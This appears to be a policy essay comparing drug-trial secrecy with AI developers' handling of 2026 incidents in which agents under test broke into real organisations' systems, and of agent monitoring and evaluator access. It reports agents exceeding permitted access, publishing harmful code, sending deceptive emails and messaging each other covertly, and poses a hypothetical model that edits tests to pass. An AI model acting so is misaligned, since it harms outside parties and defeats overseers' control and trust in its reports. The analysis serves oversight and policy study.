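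Their data suggest that companies learn from each other. Companies were more likely to start a phase 2 trial after more successes with the same mechanism, and less likely after more failures. Rival drugs for the same kind of disease had the opposite effect. Their failures encouraged new trials, presumably by reducing future competition. These estimates are less secure than the ones on reporting. Depending on which other factors the economists included, the estimated effect of a moderate increase in same-mechanism failures on the monthly chance of a new trial ranged from a fall of 1.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.1.

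Earlier research supports the idea that companies use each other's results. In a 2021 study that Cunningham and colleagues build on, Joshua Krieger found that companies became more than twice as likely to drop a project after a competitor's drug failed in the same market and technology. So companies that read about failures sometimes stop, unlike the Chinese doctors who repeated the statin trials. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Jennifer Kao's 2024 finding that companies strategically withhold trial results after a competitor wins approval, which suggests they think rivals can use what they publish.

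### Lost drugs or avoided dead ends

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that disclosure "may slow innovation". They measured trials and sites but did not count the useful drugs that patients gained or lost, so their evidence better supports a slowdown in trial activity than a slowdown in innovation.

If the company with the second antihistamine waits, a researcher counting trials would see one fewer that year, whether the wait does good or harm. If H-12 turns out to be hopeless, several hundred patients avoid a pointless trial and the company keeps its $40 million. If H-12 does well, people with hay fever get the second drug a year late.

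Suppose companies used to start 100 phase 2 trials a year and 30 of the drugs succeeded, which is close to the usual rate. After a disclosure rule they start 80. At least three things could have happened:

| | Trials started | Drugs that succeed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Companies drop only dead ends | 80 | 30 | 37.5% |
| Companies drop good and bad drugs alike | 80 | 24 | 30% |
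| Companies drop mostly long shots, some of which would have worked | 80 | 27 | 34% |

The last three rows have the same number of trials, so that count doesn't distinguish them. The success rate is a better measure, but it can be misleading because it also rises in the last row, where patients lose three drugs. Those three might be the most original of the 30, because a company that waits for others to report will tend to avoid untried ideas.

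Researchers could distinguish these cases by counting the drugs that eventually succeed, grouped by the year they entered human trials, and measuring how long each took. If the number of successful drugs held steady while the number of trials fell, disclosure mainly prevented wasteful trials. If both numbers fell in proportion, disclosure mainly deterred investment. If the number of successful drugs held steady but they arrived 200 days later, disclosure reduced waste but made patients wait longer for treatment. Researchers would also need to count the people who took part in failed trials, since sparing people from such trials is one of the main reasons for disclosure.

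A simple count would still not separate the rule's effects from those of the pandemic and other changes. A better design would compare mechanisms that several companies were pursuing in January 2017 with those that only one was pursuing. A company working alone had no rival's results to wait for, so the rule should have changed its plans much less, whereas the pandemic presumably disrupted both groups.

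Researchers could begin now, because approved drugs in the data that Cunningham and colleagues used took an average of five years from first recorded human trial to approval. Many of the successful drugs that entered trials between 2017 and 2019 should therefore have reached the market by the end of 2026. Slower drugs will take longer to count, and if a rule delays drugs, the delayed ones would look like losses at first. One of the databases the economists bought already follows each drug from early development to sale.

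## Whether AI developers repeat each other's undisclosed failures

In 2026, several AI models broke into real organisations' computers while being tested by their developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all had such incidents, and all had hired the same testing company, Irregular. If one developer had known that a test was dangerous and kept quiet while the others ran it, its secrecy would have caused the kind of harm that critics blame on drug companies.

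Developers test how well a new model can hack to decide which safeguards the public version needs. They run the model as an agent, a program that takes many steps on its own, and switch off some safeguards to measure its full ability. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the agent must break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. It is not supposed to touch anyone else's computers.

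### The dates

Most of the dates below come from the companies' own reports. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) covers tests run by outsiders. Google's dates come from Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026), and Meta's come from a letter by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). For the Australian case, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

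| Developer and target | When it happened | When the developer or tester knew | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | Irregular and the organisations from 27 July, the public on 30 July |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | The public on 18 September; no published date for the companies |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | The Australian agency on 10 September, the public later that month |
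| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July, though one team saw warning signs in late May | Hugging Face and the public by 21 July |
| OpenAI: a website, in a test by Irregular | No published date | 29 July | The public on 4 August |
| Meta: one company, in a test by Irregular | No published date | Probably late July | The public on 5 August |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: outside services, in a UK government test | From 25 July | The testers on 28 July | OpenAI on 3 August, the public on 4 August |

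The late-July date for Meta is an inference from Irregular's statement to Sabin that it notified all "relevant labs" then.

### A result that nobody had read

The break-ins during Irregular's tests look most like a repeated harmful trial. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular left the connection open. In one exercise, the simulated target company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real website and got into a database holding several hundred rows of its data.

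Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that this exercise affected "a few of our customers" and that different models attacked the same website. OpenAI and Google both describe a made-up company that had the same name as a real one. So more than one developer's model attacked the same real organisation in the same flawed test.

The first of the four conditions for blaming secrecy for a harmful drug trial was met here, because an earlier result had been in the records of Anthropic's tests since April. The other developers could not see it, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had seen it. It was as if H-12's maker had recorded every patient's heart tracing and nobody had looked at the tracings. A law requiring developers to report what they know would therefore have made no difference before 24 July.

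The incidents were hard to find by chance. Anthropic eventually checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing one. Irregular says ordinary security monitoring is of little use in a hacking test, because it flags almost everything the model is supposed to do. But Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look.

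Irregular says the issue came from a single exercise, but Anthropic describes three incidents in three different exercises, including one in which its model Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents. Without that number, and without dates for Meta's test and OpenAI's, outsiders can't work out how many break-ins came after the first.

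### What one disclosure set off

Unlike the drug cases, the AI cases left a record of how developers reacted to a disclosure. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The announcement prompted Anthropic to start its review on 23 July, and it stopped all its hacking tests the same day. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about the break-in that had occurred during OpenAI's test, and mentioned related incidents at other developers. Within eight days, OpenAI's disclosure had exposed failures at several other companies and another at OpenAI.

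This is much better evidence that disclosure changes behaviour than anything in the lorcainide or TGN1412 cases. It also suggests that an earlier disclosure might have prevented some of the later break-ins. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. If OpenAI had said so publicly, Anthropic might have checked its own records eight weeks sooner. Irregular would then have closed the connection in early June, before any break-ins later that month or in July.

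This argument has two weak points. Google's incidents date from May, so they had probably already happened. A short notice that some agents had got online would also have alarmed people far less than news that they had broken into Hugging Face. Other developers might well have ignored it, since OpenAI itself did not grasp what its team had seen. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signals.

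OpenAI repeated its own failure. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal system, and the next day the security team opened an investigation. The people in charge of it did not know what the other team had seen in May. They closed the gaps they had found, rebuilt the system and restarted the hacking tests. By 8 July the agents were online again, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face. Rules about sharing results with outsiders would not have helped, because one OpenAI team had not passed the warning to another.

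Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. It stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that they had already been cancelled.

#### The British test

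The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several developers, began a hacking exercise with AI agents on 25 July. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It named some systems as out of bounds but did not say how the agents were allowed to use the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its model took two of them. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* describes how Mythos 5 invented online identities, put harmful code into a real software project and sent deceptive emails to real programmers.

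This incident comes closest to meeting the four conditions. Anthropic found out on 24 July that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test, and the institute started testing the same model the next day. If the institute had known about the attack, it might have set clearer limits on internet use, the lack of which it has since named as a possible cause.

But it's hard to blame Anthropic for this. It had known for one day, the exercise began on a Saturday, and nobody has said whether Anthropic warned the institute privately. The institute could have read OpenAI's announcement, made four days earlier, but still ran the exercise with internet access. A call on the Monday might have ended the exercise a day sooner than the institute's own monitoring did. So the best example of harm from an undisclosed result involves a delay of a few days, whereas the lorcainide result went unpublished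 for 13 years.

### Developers that knew and stayed silent

Google is the clearest case of a developer that knew about a failure and chose not to tell the public. Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July, and Google confirmed them about seven weeks later, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google had decided against an announcement because its model had done no damage and had stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. Google did tell the three companies and the federal authorities.

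Google's silence probably did not lead to another break-in. Irregular had already told its affected customers and fixed the problem, and Anthropic had published the main lesson for everyone else on 30 July. But because of Google's silence, it looked to the public for seven weeks as though three developers had been affected, when at least four had been.

The Medicare case is more troubling. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government about the break-in. For up to 55 of those days, OpenAI had apparently not noticed the break-in, which it found by searching the records of billions of test and training runs. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency, and during that time anyone else who discovered the same weakness could have used it.

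OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, not to take part in a hacking test, and it got round the portal's defences to reach files that were not public. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. By 12 August, OpenAI had evidence that an agent with an ordinary research task might break into a government website. Other developers were presumably giving their own agents similar tasks, but the warnings they had received so far were mostly about hacking tests, and they did not hear about this break-in until late September. Nobody has reported a second break-in that an earlier warning would have prevented, but OpenAI's silence left other developers more exposed than any other silence in 2026.

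The agency was also slow. OpenAI had written to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and they took until 15 September to confirm the weakness and take the portal offline. Three days later, the agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Silence is reasonable while a weakness is still open, because an announcement would attract attackers. That reason was much weaker by then because the portal was already offline, although his staff were still checking what the agent had done.

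#### The German wiki

OpenAI officials also knew that the company's agents had taken over a disused German website for software developers in the spring of 2026, and decided not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and published their findings in early September. OpenAI answered that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described.

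That view is defensible for one website, since nobody seems to have lost any data. But the agents were using an outside service to do things nobody had asked for, and agents did the same on a larger scale before the attack on Hugging Face. Episodes that each look too minor to report can form a pattern that is worth reporting. Drug regulators face a similar problem with side effects, so they collect reports of single cases even though one case proves nothing on its own.

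On 16 September OpenAI published six more reports of unexpected behaviour, the oldest from October 2025, and promised to issue others regularly. In the oldest case, a model that could not find a source for an answer put a file on the internet and tried to cite it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing some investigation within 12, but has set no deadline for complex cases. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting an outside organisation also have no deadline, only a first notice "as soon as possible". That would explain why the Medicare break-in is not among the first six reports.

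### What the shared contractor could pass on

Irregular was in a better position than any developer to stop the repetition, because it had built the flawed exercise, ran it for several customers and had access to the records. A developer that wants to warn its rivals has to admit a failure of its own. But if Irregular had noticed the April break-in at the time, it could have corrected the exercise before Google's test in May without telling anyone whose model was involved.

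Once Irregular knew what had happened, it told its customers within days. Semafor reports that Irregular also cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

But a contractor depends on its customers' goodwill, and that affects what it tells everyone else. In August, The Record asked Irregular whether the flaw had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular declined to say, although by its own later account it had told the relevant developers in late July, and Google was one of them. In its public report in mid-August, Irregular said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment until September. Irregular may not have counted Google's case as relevant, or the sentence may have been wrong. Either way, a reader of the report would have concluded that no other developer was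 involved.

A contractor's warning also reaches only its own customers. Any developer that tested its models in-house or hired someone else had to wait for Anthropic's post. Irregular itself has called for clearer ways to share information between organisations, including agreeing in advance who may see a test's records.

### Who could hold every developer's file

No public body holds files from every AI developer the way the FDA holds files from every drug sponsor. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public register of AI incidents. One entry, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), appeared the day after Meta's announcement. A register like this makes known cases easier to compare, but no one can learn from it about a case that a developer has kept to itself.

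Several laws now require developers to report some incidents to a government. The main rules, and one voluntary agreement, are as follows.

| Rule | What it covers | Who receives the report, and when | What other developers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | "Critical safety incidents", mostly those involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | Anonymous yearly totals, from 2027 |
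| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Largely the same incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | The office's yearly report |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | "Serious incidents"; the code includes serious cyberattacks that involve the model | The European Commission's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Nothing as a matter of course |
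| Frontier Model Forum agreement (2025) | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities that members choose to share | Other member companies, with no public deadline | Members only |

#### California and New York

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is death or injury caused by theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The third is death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test meant to provoke it does not count.

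Nobody was hurt in any of the 2026 incidents, and the damage was far below $1 billion. So only the fourth kind could apply, and it doesn't fit Irregular's tests, where the models used a connection that someone had left open. Whether it fits the attack on Hugging Face is arguable. OpenAI's agents got round its controls, but a lawyer could say that they broke through them without deceiving anyone, or that a hacking test is meant to provoke such behaviour. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events, and he seems to be right about most of them.

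Even the incident reports that the law requires would not reach other developers, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The state may pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but will publish only anonymous combined figures. In the terms used for drugs, this is close to full secrecy. The Office of Emergency Services also has no power to approve a test before it starts, so it can't put one on hold as the FDA can with a trial. New York's law sets a much shorter reporting deadline but has the same gap.

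#### The European Union

European rules come closer to covering what happened. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

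However, the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. A developer could therefore argue that the Act does not cover many of these incidents, even though its models run with the fewest safeguards before release. The AI Office must also keep confidential information secret, and the Act does not require it to warn other developers.

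The Medicare case shows why it matters who receives a report. If all three deadlines had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under New York's rule, by 17 August under the European code and by 27 August under California's rule. All three dates are at least two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. But the reports would have gone to New York, Brussels and Sacramento, so Australia would have found out sooner only if one of those offices had passed the news on.

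#### The developers' own agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all members. Of the four arrangements, this is the only one meant to pass warnings between developers, and it could do so without informing the public.

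There is no public evidence that members used the agreement to share a warning in 2026. In the published accounts, Anthropic learned about the risk from OpenAI's public announcement, and OpenAI learned about its own break-in from Irregular. The members may have exchanged warnings in private, but if they did so promptly, it's odd that Anthropic started its review only after reading the announcement. The agreement is voluntary, so members can leave out failures they would rather not admit. It also doesn't help developers outside the forum.

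#### Proposals since the incidents

The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes OpenAI as saying that there is no industry-wide standard yet for disclosing such cases. OpenAI wants to write one with other developers and regulators, and is working on a way to report incidents to the US government. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) argues for compulsory independent audits, which his Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require. A duty to report would not have revealed the break-ins that nobody had noticed, but an auditor could have found them.

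Information Age reports that Australia's government plans an AI safety law for 2027. Because of the Medicare break-in, its drafters will probably favour a short deadline for notifying an organisation that an AI agent has entered its system. That would have helped Services Australia, which runs the portal. To protect the next organisation, the law would also have to let the government send other developers a short, anonymised description of what went wrong, like the one Irregular sent its customers in July.

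## Where the comparison between drugs and AI holds and where it fails

Several writers have asked what AI regulators could learn from the FDA, mostly about whether governments should approve AI models before companies release them. But an approval system also determines who has to produce evidence about a product and who can see that evidence, so their work is relevant to secrecy.

### Evidence that exists because the FDA can refuse a drug

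Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks people know much of what they do about drugs because the FDA can refuse to approve them. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Benamouzig and Carpenter define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government power to veto based on the results. A company can't sell a molecule without permission, so it pays for the trials. On Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* in 2025, Carpenter said that without the FDA's veto there would be fewer randomised trials, and people would have "far less information" about the drugs they take. They would also know less about doses, because trials show how much of a drug is enough.

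If Carpenter is right, people who want openness about AI may ask for test results that don't exist, a problem that critics of drug companies mostly don't face. H-12's maker has trial results to hide because it needed them for the FDA. American law doesn't require an AI developer to run comparable tests before it releases a model. Results were also missing for BIA 10-2474, whose maker had never run the relevant enzyme tests.

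The results AI developers do have are usually harder to interpret than drug trial results. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results apply outside the test's specific settings. A model that behaves well in 300 simulated offices may behave differently in a real one, whereas a trial of H-12 in 300 people with hay fever is a fair guide to how the next patient will respond.

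The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, describes the FDA as a producer of knowledge. Companies must submit large amounts of internal documentation. The agency turns this into material for the public and adds its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's. This description is fair for approved drugs, but not for abandoned ones like H-12.

AI Now wants AI developers to keep similar records, partly so that outside auditors have something to inspect. It is more hesitant about publishing those records, because a start-up might worry about losing its advantage to a bigger company. It suggests further study of how much to publish, from only what the public needs to check a conclusion to everything the company submitted. The rosiglitazone trial shows the risk of publishing too little, since its summaries left out heart problems that were in the patients'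 files.

AI Now also points out that makers of general-purpose AI seldom make specific, testable claims. The paroxetine trial had a list of planned outcomes, which is how outsiders discovered that the investigators had switched them. If an AI developer never states in advance what would count as a failure, readers can't tell whether it later changed its criteria, however much it publishes.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed process for approving the most capable models, based mainly on how the United States certifies aircraft. A regulator would authorise training before it began, set safety requirements during it, and check the developer's experiments afterwards. The paper presents approval as a way to close the gap between what companies know and what everyone else knows. But the process would also require the regulator to keep companies' information secure in order to protect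 competition. Rival developers might therefore learn almost nothing, even though the regulator would learn a great deal. If a developer abandoned a model during training, information about that model could stay almost entirely secret.

### Finding out why a model misbehaves

Suppose a model called M-1 cheats on programming tasks. When it can't fix a faulty program, it edits the test so that the program appears to pass. This behavior has at least three possible explanations. M-1 may have picked up the habit from text it was trained on. Reinforcement learning, a training stage in which the developer rewards successful answers, may have rewarded cheating that nobody noticed. Or the instructions may have been unclear, and M-1 would not cheat if someone told it not to.

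Anyone with access to M-1 can try clearer instructions. To separate the other two explanations, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. If the copy from just before reinforcement learning never cheats and the later ones do, the rewards probably caused the cheating. The same kind of comparison ruled out the histamine receptor in the example of H-12 and K-7.

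| What the developer withholds | What outsiders can't find out |
|---|---|
| Training data and rewards | What taught M-1 to cheat |
| Checkpoints and records of activity inside the model | When it started, and what happens inside the model when it cheats |
| Safety methods that failed | Whether the fix they are planning has already been tried |
| Test results | How often M-1 cheats, and whether its developer knew |

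Failed safety methods are probably the hardest of these to trace. Outsiders can see in the trial registry that H-12's trial ended early, but no similar registry lists a developer's safety experiments, so other researchers wouldn't know what to ask for.

Outsiders also find it harder to repeat work on AI than pharmacologists do to repeat work on drugs. Van Esbroeck and colleagues could make BIA 10-2474 in their own laboratories because its structure was public, but nobody outside the company could remake M-1. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million in 2024, and companies seldom publish the method. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's AI Index, reports that developers release most models without the code used to train them. Even companies that let anyone download a model's weights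 withhold some information about how they trained it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable releases of this kind and found that none came with the full information about training data that the usual definition of open source AI requires.

On the other hand, AI researchers can study behaviour much more easily, because they can run M-1 a thousand times in an afternoon without putting a volunteer at risk. They can also look inside downloadable models, which Mozilla estimates are about four months behind the best closed ones. If M-1's developer won't share its checkpoints, a university group may be able to study the same kind of cheating in an open model, much as researchers learned about BIA 10-2474's target from other companies' drugs.

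### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use the models and what effects this has.

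The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the change, because Wan and colleagues had rewritten the criteria and several companies, including xAI, were in the index for the first time. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) advises readers to be careful with the comparison because the criteria changed. The scores of Amazon, Anthropic and Google fell by only two to six points, which the new criteria alone might explain. But OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37, and some companies did stop publishing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024 AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed how much computing and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

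The index counts what companies publish, so a high score doesn't mean that outsiders can explain a model's behaviour. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlap with the benchmarks it reports, which are fixed sets of questions used to test models. This omission matters more here than its share of the index score suggests, because if a model has seen the questions during training, a high benchmark score may reflect memory instead of ability.

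Without access to a model's training data, an outsider can't directly test the simplest alternative explanation for a good result, which is that the model was trained on the test questions. Researchers can write new questions and see whether the score drops, but a drop might only mean that the new questions are harder. The developer could find out by searching its own training data.

### Claims that outsiders did test

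In other cases outsiders got enough information to test a developer's claims. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 included an argument about whether Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument using unpublished material and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR published a second version of its review to account for them.

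OpenAI monitors its own agents for misbehaviour, and its case that it can use them safely inside the company depends partly on that monitoring system. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat the system and found several new weaknesses. If OpenAI had reported a month without incidents and said its monitors would have caught any, outsiders would now have reason to doubt that claim.

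In the third case, two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran their internal safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025, and OpenAI published its findings that August. A company that develops both the model and the test may have unintentionally trained the model to pass that test, and a competitor's tests are a good check on this. But the exercise covered only models that were already public, so neither company had to reveal how it had trained them.

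In the first two cases, the outsiders needed access that ordinary readers don't have, so publication alone would not have been enough. They then published their conclusions, which let other people use them. This resembles Ross and colleagues' work on rofecoxib, except that the AI companies gave the outsiders access voluntarily.

### Who is wronged by a repeated test

One reason to publish drug trials is that sponsors owe something to the participants who took the risk. That reason doesn't apply to most AI tests, which have no participants. If two developers separately test whether their models can write malicious software, the repetition takes extra computing and staff time, but it doesn't put more patients on a placebo as a repeated drug trial can.

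If a developer found a safety method that worked and kept it secret, people who used other companies' models would be the closest equivalent to a placebo group. They would go without a protection that the developer already knew how to provide. The secrecy would harm them whether or not anyone repeated the test.

The people affected by the break-ins of 2026 had not agreed to take part in a test, and the organisation whose database Claude entered presumably didn't know that one was taking place. American rules on ethics boards cover research on human subjects. A hacking test formally has none, so those rules did not require anyone to weigh the risk to outsiders beforehand. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".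 These are allegations, and the 80 incidents may not all have involved a test or hurt anyone outside the company.

The injuries were far milder than organ failure, but they are harder to justify because nobody had asked the owners of these systems for consent. A volunteer's informed consent can make a risky trial acceptable. The developer first owes the owners proper containment, then prompt notice if containment fails. Publishing the failure matters when it helps another developer avoid the same mistake. A developer that repeats a test on a properly sealed computer wrongs nobody, even if ten rivals have already run it.

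### Reasons for secrecy that drug companies don't have

#### Attackers

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it does not publish all its safety work because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Drug companies have the second reason but rarely the first. A poisoner would gain little from knowing that H-12 blocks a heart channel, since deadlier substances are easy to find, but a criminal could immediately use instructions for making M-1 ignore its safeguards. Software companies often fix a weakness before describing it publicly, but an AI developer may have no complete fix for a weakness in a model.

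This justifies withholding working methods of attack, but not the fact that a test went wrong or the discovery that a certain reward teaches models to cheat. Developers also withhold a good deal for other reasons. METR (2026) looked at five passages that Anthropic had removed from a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, one for public safety and four to protect intellectual property.

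METR thought that disclosing any of the five redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, though it had a reservation about part of one. So the redactions were mostly made for commercial reasons and did little harm, and it is reassuring that an independent group had read them.

#### Copying

A drug company that reads H-12's file still needs years of trials before it can sell its own drug, but an AI developer that reads about a better training method might use it in its next model. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models even from its most trusted evaluators, because they may also work for other companies.

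If open models are only four months behind, though, many of these secrets can't stay valuable for long, and publishing training details after a year would probably do a developer little harm. The gap might be shorter if companies hid less, so its size doesn't prove that secrecy is worthless. A year is much too long to wait for a warning that a test is dangerous. The public should want developers to copy each other's safety methods, and a developer that shares one loses much only if the method also makes its model more useful.

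#### New versions

The drug H-12 will be the same molecule in 2050, but a developer may replace the model M-1 within months, so an outside review of a model can easily be out of date when it appears. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it and Anthropic published their tests of each other's models. METR's review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 report is dated 8 May, and its review of the same part of the August report came out on 5 November.

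A score goes out of date faster than an explanation. If one of the rewards taught M-1 to cheat, a successor trained with the same reward will probably learn to cheat too. H-12's result matters to the maker of a nausea drug for the same reason. Some warnings become more urgent with time. OpenAI attributed the incidents at its outside testers partly to recent models' growing abilities, so a test that was safe with last year's model may be dangerous with this year's.

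#### No reward for publishing

An AI developer that publishes its results gets nothing like data exclusivity in return. But exclusivity doesn't reward drug companies for publishing failures either, and failures are a large part of what critics want AI developers to disclose. On this point, the two industries are more alike than the difference in exclusivity suggests.

Customers may give companies some reward for disclosure. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned on average about five times as many points for describing how they built their models as the other nine did. But Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. Under an approval system like the one in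 *Certified Safe*, permission to release a model would reward companies at least for showing the results to the regulator.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Suppose M-1's developer learns that one of its rewards teaches models to cheat. If it publishes the finding, every other developer can check its own rewards that day. But the developer decides what to publish, and readers can't tell what it has left out.

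A regulator with the right powers could demand the missing parts and compare several companies' files. But the incident-reporting laws passed so far probably wouldn't cover a model that cheats on a programming test, and they don't require the regulator to warn other developers.

Evaluators who work inside the company might notice the problem before the developer does, or show that the developer's explanation is wrong. This is a form of what the drug field calls controlled access, and it depends on the company's willingness to let evaluators in.

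Outside testers have worked with AI developers for years. OpenAI has supported tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going much further by embedding independent evaluators in the companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, with "employee-like access".

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the developers they assess.

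On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish.

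OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their main terms are below, along with those for METR at Anthropic. Most of the details on OpenAI come from *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi that quotes the announcements.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legal advice or, in general, model architecture |
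| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, over four months | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
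| Goodfire at OpenAI | Activity inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement is close to what Amodei proposed, but OpenAI's falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none can read its internal chat. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

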